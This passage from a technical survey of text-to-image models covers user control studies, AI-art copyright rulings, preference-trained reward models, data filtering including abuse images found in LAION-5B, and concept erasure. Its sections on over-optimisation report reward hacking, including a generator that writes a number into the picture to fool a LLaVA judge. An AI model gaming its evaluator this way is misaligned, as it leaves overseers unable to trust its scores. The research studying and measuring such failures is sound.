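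Jahani and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that later attempts are often no better than earlier ones. They compared whole groups, and a group can gain slightly by writing longer prompts even if any single edit is about as likely to make the image worse as better. The weakest participants gained most from the better model, but the study found no significant difference between skill levels in the gain from changed prompts.

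Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite participants' prompts erased 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target or slightly changed what the participant meant.

Rewriting prompts helped in GenOlympiad, the 2026 benchmark of difficult prompts, where rewrites by GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score. The choice of rewriter matters, since Hu and colleagues got almost no overall improvement from PromptEnhancer-32B. But the task was also different from the one in the 2023 experiment. A benchmark prompt contains every requirement for the picture, so a capable language model can work out what to draw. In the 2023 experiment, the participant could see the target but GPT-4 couldn't, so every detail it invented was a guess. A rewriter that helps with difficult requests can therefore still do harm when the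 user has left out something specific.

### Reachable and controllable sets

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, has a stricter way to ask whether a system can be steered. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply it to language and image models. They first choose something measurable, such as the number of apples in a picture. The reachable set $R(x_0)$ contains every value that some allowed series of prompts can produce from a starting point $x_0$, such as an earlier conversation. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting point:

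$$C = \bigcap_{x_0} R(x_0)$$

If a model can draw anywhere from 0 to 12 apples in a new chat, but only 1 to 5 after a long conversation about a single apple, the controllable set can't be larger than 1 to 5. In practice, the researchers include a value in the set if the model can reach it from at least 90% of starting points.

Nobody can try every prompt, so they estimate these sets by sampling. Suppose there are $N$ possible values. If a value turns up with probability of at least $p$, the chance that $m$ independent samples all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one such value is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

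$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

For counts from 0 to 20, $N$ is 21. With $\delta$ and $p$ both at 0.05, the fraction is $-6.04 / -0.0513 = 117.8$, so 118 pictures are enough. If none of them contains 14 apples, a researcher can be 95% confident that the model produces 14 apples less than 5% of the time.

If the requests are spread evenly over 21 counts, even a model that always produces the requested count will produce each one only 4.8% of the time, just under the threshold of $p = 5\%$. Lowering $p$ to 1/21 raises the number of pictures required to 124.

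Researchers can use the formula without knowing how the model works, which makes it useful for hosted services. But its guarantee holds only for the prompts they sample. Even if the prompt "14 apples" never produces 14 apples, a differently worded prompt might.

In the first image test, the prompts had the form "White background. [number] [objects]", with 80 kinds of object and numbers from 0 to 20. An object detector counted the results. The best model, a version of FLUX labelled FLUX-s, had a median average error of 3.52 objects across the 80 kinds. A model that drew ten objects every time would be off by 5.2 on average. The number of objects FLUX-s drew rose with the number requested, with a correlation above 0.9, so a user could steer it towards more or fewer objects but not reliably to an exact number. The detector may have caused some of the error, especially in crowded pictures.

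Location was harder to control. Cheng and colleagues asked for one object in the centre or one of the four corners. The models placed the object most often in the centre, then in the bottom corners, and least often in the top corners. FLUX-s placed objects in all five positions over the whole test, but often not in the one requested.

A model can produce the full range of an attribute without letting users control which value they get. Saturation, the intensity of the colours, is the clearest example. When prompts requested saturations between 0% and 100%, FLUX-s and Stable Diffusion XL produced pictures across the full range, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so the number in the prompt had almost no effect. A user who needs 30% saturation would do better to set it in a photo editor.

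The framework covers more than these image experiments tested. The object-count test started only from an empty context, so it measured which counts models can reach from there and how well they follow the request. It didn't test whether an earlier conversation makes some counts unreachable, which matters more now that people edit pictures in long chats.

### Do the results hold for the models of 2026?

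None of the three studies tested a GPT Image or Nano Banana model, and newer models follow prompts better. Nano Banana Pro's strict score for quantity and precision in GenOlympiad was 17.1, compared with 1.3 for Google's first Nano Banana. Better prompt following should reduce the failures in which a participant described the goal well but the model didn't follow the description, though newer models still struggle with exact numbers.

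Better prompt following doesn't help people who can't describe what they want. In the user study for *OnomaCompass* (2026), a tool for exploring textures with words and images, participants also tried Nano Banana for comparison. They praised its control when they could name a clear target, including control over which parts of an object got which texture. When they couldn't, they got stuck or fell back on familiar ideas. Some said that prompting "can only express what is already in my head". They also found that the chat kept them on a single line of development instead of offering several options. These comments concern one kind of task and aren't measurements, but they point to the same weakness that the picture-choosing interface addresses.

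Reference photos, marks on the image and clarifying questions also help users get around the problem, so the 60% failure rate is probably higher than someone using a current service with all its tools would see. That rate comes from text prompts on models from 2022 to 2024, and neither GenOlympiad nor *OnomaCompass* repeats the measurement on later models.

### Control as a test of authorship

In the United States, copyright in a generated picture depends largely on how much a person controlled it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) denies protection where there is "insufficient human control over the expressive elements", and for that reason does not accept prompts alone as a basis for copyright.

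The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* explains that, on this view, if the person giving the instructions has no influence over how the artist carries them out, even detailed instructions are only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The Office took its focus on control from joint authorship cases, in which courts weigh how much control each contributor had.

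The Copyright Office also relied on how the models behave. TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* notes that identical prompts can produce different pictures. According to Copyright Alliance, the Office found that adding details or prompting repeatedly didn't solve the problem, because the systems still left things out or added things nobody had requested.

Vafa and colleagues' results support that last observation. The point about identical prompts is weaker because it doesn't apply where a service lets users fix the seed. But even then, users can't predict what a new prompt will produce, and being able to predict the output seems closer to what the Office means by control.

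The U.S. Copyright Office does protect other human contributions. If someone uploads their own drawing and it remains visible in the output, they keep the copyright in that part. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes guidance under which a person can also gain protection by selecting, arranging or modifying generated material creatively enough. Mills (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* that the Office protected the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the individual AI-generated images. In January 2025, the Office registered a single picture on similar grounds, Kent Keirsey's *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which he made by repeatedly repainting parts of a generated image and choosing which results to keep.

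A user's claim to authorship depends largely on whether they work on the picture or only describe it. Users who rely on sketches, masks and edits therefore have a better claim than those who only write prompts.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's lawsuit tests whether enough prompting can make a user the author of a generated image under copyright law. He made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and it won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The US Copyright Office refused to register it that December and turned down two requests to reconsider. Allen sued in September 2024.

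Allen says he refined the picture through more than 600 prompts. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that Midjourney is a creative tool like a camera. He cites *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case in which the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde. In January 2026 the Copyright Office asked the court to uphold its refusal. The Office maintains that refining or curating AI output isn't enough unless the applicant limits the claim to their own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026).

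The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on July 7, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

The user studies provide evidence for both sides. GPT-4o achieved most of the human improvement with 20 blind rewrites, which suggests that a long series of prompts can work largely as repeated draws from which the user keeps the best. But Jahani and colleagues found that people adjust their prompts to a model and get better pictures as a result. Neither study followed anyone through 600 prompts, and a person who works on one picture for that long may learn far more than a participant in one short session.

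The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. On March 2, 2026, it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but in that case Stephen Thaler had named the AI system itself as the author. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a newer dispute, over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character that looks like a cartoon stick. The character took seven prompts to create, far fewer than Allen used.

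### Chinese rulings

Chinese courts have reached different conclusions about copyright in AI-generated pictures. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had contributed his own intellectual effort by choosing and adjusting the prompts and settings. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because it found too little original human expression in them.

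National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) reports that a court in Shanghai has since denied copyright protection to six sets of Midjourney prompts. The plaintiff wrote them in 2022, asking for jellyfish, mushrooms, koi and other natural subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. Whether prompts are protected is a separate question from who owns the resulting pictures, so the ruling doesn't contradict the one in Beijing.

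## Training on human judgements

Training on human judgements changes the model itself, so it affects every picture the model makes afterwards, whereas prompts, sketches and edits control one picture at a time. People compare pictures, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The generator then trains to produce pictures that the reward model scores highly. People can't do this scoring themselves because a single training run can need 50,000 scores in four hours.

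### Collecting the judgements

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators for *ImageReward* through a data company and trained them with written criteria. Each prompt came from a real user and had four to nine pictures. The annotators rated every picture for fidelity, harmlessness and how well it matched the prompt, then ranked the set from best to worst. In two months they produced 136,892 comparisons.

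An annotator judging pictures made from someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Pick-a-Pic* by asking the people who wrote the prompts. Their web app shows users two pictures for their own prompt. The user picks one or declares a tie, and the app replaces the rejected picture with a new one.

The third large collection is the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), which researchers use to train a series of reward models called HPS. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version of the dataset, which adds high-quality photographs and images from newer generators.

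| Dataset | Judgements | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Trained annotators | 65.3% between annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | 968,965 | 6,394 users of the app | Outsiders matched the user 68.0% of the time |
| HPD v2 | 798,090 | Hired annotators | 59.9% |
| HPD v3 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 76.5% |

Only the two HPD figures are directly comparable, because the other studies calculated agreement differently. Pick-a-Pic's outsiders were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Its measure gives partial credit for ties, and random guessing would have scored 56.8% on it.

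Agreement also depends on which pictures people compare. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, but only 66.0% of the time when comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DALL-E 2. People readily agree when one picture is much worse, but as models improve, more comparisons depend on taste.

### From choices to a score

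A reward model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a number $r$. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred picture. Suppose two pictures show the red cube on the blue sphere, and a rater chooses the first. If the reward model gives them 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If it swaps the scores, the probability is 0.31, the loss is 1.17 and the correction to the scores is more than twice as strong.

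When raters disagree about a pair of pictures, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing a picture equals its share of the votes. If 65% choose the first picture, the loss is lowest when its score is $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$ higher than the second's. The scores therefore reflect the size of the majority, but not who was in the minority or why they disagreed.

PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, slightly more often than the outsiders did. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it sometimes favoured a prettier picture over one that followed the prompt more faithfully. On the newer pictures in HPD v3, PickScore's accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3. Most of HPSv3's advantage comes from starting with a language model that also accepts pictures. Starting with CLIP and using the same training data gave an accuracy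 of only 63.5%.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

The generator can learn from the scores through reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to high scores more likely. This requires the probability of each choice, but computing the probability that a diffusion model produces a particular picture is impractical because many denoising paths lead to it.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by treating each denoising step as a decision. Their method is called DDPO. At step $t$ the model has the prompt $c$ and a noisy picture $x_t$, and it "decides" on a slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. Each step draws from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. The reward arrives only when the picture is finished, and the weights move in the direction

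$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

In practice, the software subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each picture's reward. Training then makes all the steps that produced an above-average picture more likely, and those that produced a below-average one less likely. The method doesn't identify which step made a picture good.

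Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 using a reward model trained on 176,000 human ratings of how attractive images were. The training prompts named 45 common animals. The model's pictures of animals changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, and so did its pictures of animals and household objects that weren't in the training prompts. The raters' taste can therefore affect the images a model produces for prompts that none of them saw.

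ImageReward uses a more direct method. It traces the score's gradient back through the reward model into the generator, which shows how each weight should change to raise the score. It does this only in the last quarter of the denoising steps, because earlier guesses at the finished picture are too rough to score reliably.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves. As *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains, it replaces the probability of a whole picture with the error in predicting its noise. Let $E$ be this error for the model in training and $E_0$ the error of a frozen copy of the original. In simplified form, the loss is

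$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(-\beta\bigl[(E - E_0)_{\text{preferred}} - (E - E_0)_{\text{other}}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in the errors. Suppose the original's error is 0.20 on both pictures and $\beta$ is 50. If training lowers the error on the preferred picture to 0.19 and raises it on the other to 0.22, the bracket is −0.03 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. But the loss is the same if the errors rise to 0.22 and 0.25. The model can therefore satisfy this objective while getting worse at both pictures, as long as it gets worse at the rejected one faster.

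According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), the developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on more than 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. This method needs no new images during training, but the judgements cover only images from older models, so the pairs can't include flaws that only newer models have. *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts the approach to few-step generators, lists the sources of the pairs as Stable Diffusion 2.1, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and early variants of XL.

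### Flow-GRPO

Online methods avoid this gap by scoring the model's current pictures throughout training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought online reinforcement learning to flow-matching models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. These models normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, so there are no choices along the way to reward. *Flow-GRPO* adds random noise at each step and adjusts the formula to keep the overall distribution of pictures the same.

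For each prompt, the model makes a group of pictures, and each picture's reward $R_i$ becomes a comparison with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

For counting prompts, the reward is one minus the relative error. If the prompt is for four giraffes and the pictures contain 4, 3, 5 and 2, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The values of $A$ are then 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first picture more likely and the last one less likely.

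Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards from GenEval's automatic checks raised its GenEval score from 63% to 95%. Accuracy rose from 24% to 99% on positions and from 50% to 95% on counts. A separate run rewarded correct spelling on signs and raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Training used 10 denoising steps per picture instead of 40, which made it more than four times faster.

The 95% overstates the progress, because the model trained on the same checker that graded it, and that checker makes mistakes. But the model also learned something more general. When asked for five or six objects after training on two to four, it succeeded 48% of the time, up from 13%. Its score for spatial relations on T2I-CompBench nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, although texture got slightly worse. In both training runs, programs supplied the rewards instead of people, which works for counts and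 spelling but not for whether a picture looks good.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

A reward model is accurate only on pictures similar to the ones people judged. As the generator is trained to score higher, it may produce pictures that the reward model overrates, a failure called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Black and colleagues produced an extreme case by rewarding pictures for being hard to compress, and the model eventually drew only noise. They also trained on ImageReward and checked the results with a separate attractiveness score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the attractiveness score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures.

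In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model, separately on several rewards. HPS v2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated, unrealistic colours. An object detector led to plain scenes with the required objects in the middle, which made them easy to detect. Under every reward, the pictures had structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

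The reward models often fail to detect such faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one was intact and the other had visible faults. HPS v2 gave the intact picture a higher score in only 53% of the pairs, and a popular attractiveness score did so in 42%, worse than chance. ImageReward did best of the eight existing models, at 68%. Combining HPS v2 with the object detector made training steadier, but the colours stayed too strong and the faults remained.

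Training on human judgements can also make a model's images lose variety. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns among the typical symptoms, and suggests that applying the same reward at every denoising step causes them.

### Staying close to the original model

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, express many training methods as versions of this trade-off. The model should maximise

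$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)] - \tau\, D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}})$$

where $D$ measures how much the new denoising steps differ from the original ones, and $\tau$ sets the price of that difference. DDPO is the case $\tau = 0$. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most common choice, the ideal new model produces pictures with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(x_0 \mid c) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x_0 \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x_0,c)/\tau}$$

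Suppose the original model draws a prompt as a photograph half the time and as a painting half the time, and 65% of raters prefer the painting. As calculated above, the reward difference is 0.62. With $\tau = 1$, the new model draws paintings 65% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With $\tau = 0.1$, it does so 99.8% of the time, and with no penalty it always does. Maximising a majority's preference is therefore enough to reduce variety, even if the reward model has no flaws.

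Flow-GRPO shows how the penalty affects DeQA and ImageReward, two automatic scores that the model didn't train on, across a varied set of prompts.

| Reward in training | Penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA image quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval's checks | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval's checks | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
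| Spelling | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For GenEval and spelling, the penalty preserved quality with almost no loss of the trained skill. In the PickScore runs, the scores looked good even without the penalty, but different seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. The scores don't measure this lack of variety because they rate one picture at a time.

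Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. Black and colleagues cited work on language models suggesting that it may achieve no more than stopping training early, and they picked the last good version of each model by hand. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty worked better than stopping early, because training could reach the same high reward without the damage, though it took longer. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the original model is flawed, so staying close to it slows learning and keeps the model being trained from finding better pictures. Their method gives extra reward to good pictures that also add variety.

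Yang and colleagues' framework also suggests a way to steer a model without opening it. They leave the original network unchanged and train a small side network that corrects its noise predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, s$$

Here $s$ is the correction and $\lambda$ is its strength, which users can change after training. The side network has 12 million parameters. It needs only the model's intermediate outputs, so a provider could offer this kind of control while keeping the model's weights secret.

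They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After reinforcement learning with HPS v2 as the reward, HPS v2 scored the side network's pictures above the original model's in 70% of cases. A LoRA adapter, which unlike the side network needs access to the weights, reached 90%, and training both together reached 94%. With training on pictures that people had preferred in HPD v2, the side network scored 67% and LoRA 58%. The reinforcement-learning tests used the same reward model for training and evaluation, but human raters who compared those methods with one another also favoured the side network and its combination with LoRA over their respective baselines.

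### Whose taste the model learns

The reward models described so far receive no information about the viewer. If two groups prefer different images for the same prompt, the model can only learn a compromise or the larger group's preference.

The selection of raters affects that preference. To work on HPD v3, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Someone who agreed with the artists 65% of the time would pass about one time in eight. Ma and colleagues then trained on annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. These filters remove careless answers, but they also remove people with unusual taste and pictures that divide opinion. HPD v3's higher agreement is therefore partly a result of how its raters and training pairs were selected.

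Experts also disagree. ImageReward's researchers agreed with one another on 71.2% of comparisons, only somewhat more often than their annotators did. The artists behind HPD v3's entry test agreed with one another 80% of the time.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each person instead. It uses the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who contributed the most comparisons and holds back 50 of each user's pairs to test its predictions of their choices. This could let a model serve minority tastes, but a new user would first have to supply enough choices to learn from.

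Raters also can't correct a skewed default, such as doctors who are nearly always men, because each choice covers only two pictures.

### Language models as judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models that can interpret pictures instead. Black and colleagues used one called LLaVA to describe each generated picture, and set the reward by how closely the description matched the prompt. The original image model could not draw "a dolphin riding a bike", but it learned to during this training, helped by its progress on easier prompts. The pictures also became more like cartoons, possibly because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

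These judges can be fooled in ways that people wouldn't be. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA treated the text as evidence that there were six.

AI judgements can still be useful training data. A version of Diffusion-DPO trained on them did about as well as the one trained on human choices.

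Hong and colleagues used a language model to catch structural faults that other rewards miss. They gave it about 200 example pictures, with and without faults, and software repeatedly revised the model's instructions until it separated the two kinds well. The resulting judge, ArtifactReward, picked the intact picture in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS v2 during training raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Adding it to T2I-R1, a method that already combines several rewards, gave the best overall score, 0.404, compared with 0.392 for T2I-R1 alone and 0.278 for the untrained model.

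Two hundred examples are far fewer than HPD v3's 1.17 million judgements, so people can check them carefully. But their oversight then depends on whether the judge generalises correctly from those examples to pictures they never see.

### Rare and harmful pictures

Human ratings are a weak defence against rare but serious failures. ImageReward's annotators rated harmlessness, but their final ranking combined it with the other criteria. Pick-a-Pic blocked prompts containing sexual or otherwise unsafe phrases and banned users who generated such pictures. This made sense for a public dataset, but it left PickScore with few examples of what people would reject most strongly.

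Under the formula above, a finite penalty never reduces a probability to zero, so even a reward model that recognised every harmful picture would only make such pictures rarer. Suppose the original model makes a certain kind of harmful picture once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward for it is 5 points lower than for other pictures. With $\tau = 1$, the ideal new model makes it about once in 148,000 attempts. A service that produces 4 billion pictures a week would still make about 27,000 of this kind each week.

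## Removing content from the model itself

Training on human judgements makes unwanted pictures rarer, but the model can still produce them. To remove that ability, developers have tried filtering the training data so that the model never learns the content, and changing the weights of a finished model so that it stops producing that content (concept erasure). Both methods matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the provider's checks.

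### GLIDE without people

OpenAI did not release its full GLIDE model, which has 3.5 billion parameters. It released a smaller one with 300 million parameters, trained on a set of several hundred million pictures from which it had removed images of people, violence and two hate symbols.

Nichol and colleagues collected several thousand labelled pictures to build the people filter. CLIP turned each picture into a vector, and a simple classifier learned which vectors belonged to pictures with people. The classifier missed nobody in a check on 1,024 other pictures. A check of that size can't rule out a miss rate of 0.3%, which would mean 900,000 misses in 300 million pictures. Even so, OpenAI's testers couldn't get the published model to draw a recognizable human.

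The filtered model drew worse orange triangles and recycling symbols than a model of the same size trained on all the data, possibly because it had fewer pictures to learn from. The filtering also gave less protection when OpenAI paired the model with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered pictures. The pair produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery, though no better than existing public models did.

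### How a filter changed the balance between men and women

A commercial service that can't generate people would be of little use, so OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data more narrowly, for graphic violence and sexual content. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI explains that it set the filters to catch nearly all such images, even if they also removed many acceptable ones, because adding a capability to a model later is easier than removing one. The filters removed about 5% of the training images, and most of the removed images were within the rules.

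OpenAI tested the filters by training two GLIDE models, one on the filtered data and one on the original. The filtered model produced less explicit and graphic content. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men. The unfiltered model also favoured men, but less strongly. A likely reason is that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased.

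To correct the shift, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each picture $x$ in the filtered data then received the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so it counts four times in training. This gives more influence to pictures similar to those the filters removed. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within 1% of their original values. The weights restore the original balance without making it equal, and the unfiltered model had also drawn more male than female chief executives. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI made the filters less strict, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

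Filtering worked better against copying. Predecessors of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures. OpenAI found a few hundred cases in 50,000 prompts, nearly all of them simple graphics and all with many near-duplicates in the data. After removing near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, OpenAI repeated the test and found no copies. Human judges even slightly preferred pictures from the model trained without the near-duplicates. Software can recognize near-duplicates fairly reliably, but recognizing sexual or violent pictures requires a judgement about what they mean.

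### Abuse material in LAION-5B

Filters can also miss the worst material. The German nonprofit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared the images' digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view any. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have such material unless they had taken extraordinary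 precautions.

LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organizations had given LAION 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 matching links without opening them, including the 1,008 that the Stanford investigation had confirmed. LAION considers 2,236 an upper limit on the known material, because many of the links were probably already dead.

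That is about one link in 2.6 million, but LAION had missed them when it filtered the data before the first release. It concluded that current filters alone aren't reliable enough and recommended that other developers also use the fingerprint lists. The lists contain only images that someone has already found and reported, so new material can still get through. The repair also doesn't change old copies of the dataset or models trained on it, and LAION could only urge the people who had them to switch.

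According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI said it didn't use LAION's data. Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, which was trained on LAION data, after an audit of a LAION dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

### Why removing harmful pictures isn't enough

A model can draw a red cube on a blue sphere without having seen that arrangement, because it has learned shapes, colours and positions from other pictures. In the same way, it can combine things that are harmless or legal on their own into a harmful picture. Removing every abusive picture from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce one.

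For this reason, child-safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) tested how well removing pictures of children from the data works. As a harmless stand-in for the content a model should be unable to make, the researchers used a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. The researchers concluded that such filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made harmless subjects such as playgrounds harder to generate.

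Removing all people would avoid this particular combination, as GLIDE's filter did, but few users would accept a model that can't draw anyone.

### Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Filtering the training data requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without the most explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) instead fine-tunes an already trained model for 1,000 steps. The method, ESD, needs only the name of the concept to erase and no new images.

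The software keeps a frozen copy of the original model. At each step, it takes a partly denoised picture and has the copy predict the noise twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then trains the other model to produce this prediction when the prompt names the concept:

$$e_{\text{target}} = e_{\text{empty}} - n\,(e_{\text{concept}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

This is classifier-free guidance with its direction reversed. In the earlier example, $e_{\text{empty}}$ was $(0.2, 0.5)$ and the prompt changed it to $(0.4, 0.4)$. If that prompt names the concept to erase and $n = 1$, the target is $(0.2, 0.5) - (0.2, -0.1) = (0.0, 0.6)$. Training builds the reversal into the weights, so it no longer depends on a setting that users can change.

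In terms of probabilities, the goal is

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)^n}$$

where $P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ shows concept $c$. With $n = 1$, a picture with a 90% probability of showing the concept becomes nine times rarer relative to one with a 10% probability. Even if training reached this goal exactly, pictures of the concept would still be possible.

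The choice of layers to train depends on the concept being removed. To remove an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues train only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt's words to the picture, so other styles change little. To remove nudity, they train the other layers, because nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely pictures were to be by particular modern artists or from a particular series. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by similar artists. ESD lowered the imitations' average to 1.12, while using the artist's name as a negative prompt lowered it only to 2.22.

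For nudity, the researchers used 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate content. Software detected exposed body parts in 796 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, 417 of version 2.0's and 134 of those made with ESD. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so its lower count may not come entirely from filtering. Raising $n$ removed more nudity but also damaged the model's pictures of ordinary objects:

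| Erasure strength $n$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing a concept can degrade related content even at low strength. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) notes that erasing "nudity" worsens pictures of a "woman" or a "person". Some concepts are also only partly erased. When ESD was applied to "church", it sometimes removed the crosses but left the building.

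### Editing the weights with a formula

A second method, UCE, calculates new weights directly, in less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use the fact that cross-attention multiplies each word vector $c$ by a matrix $W$ to get its keys or values. To erase an artist, the new matrix should treat the artist's name like a general word such as "art", while treating the concepts on a list to preserve as before:

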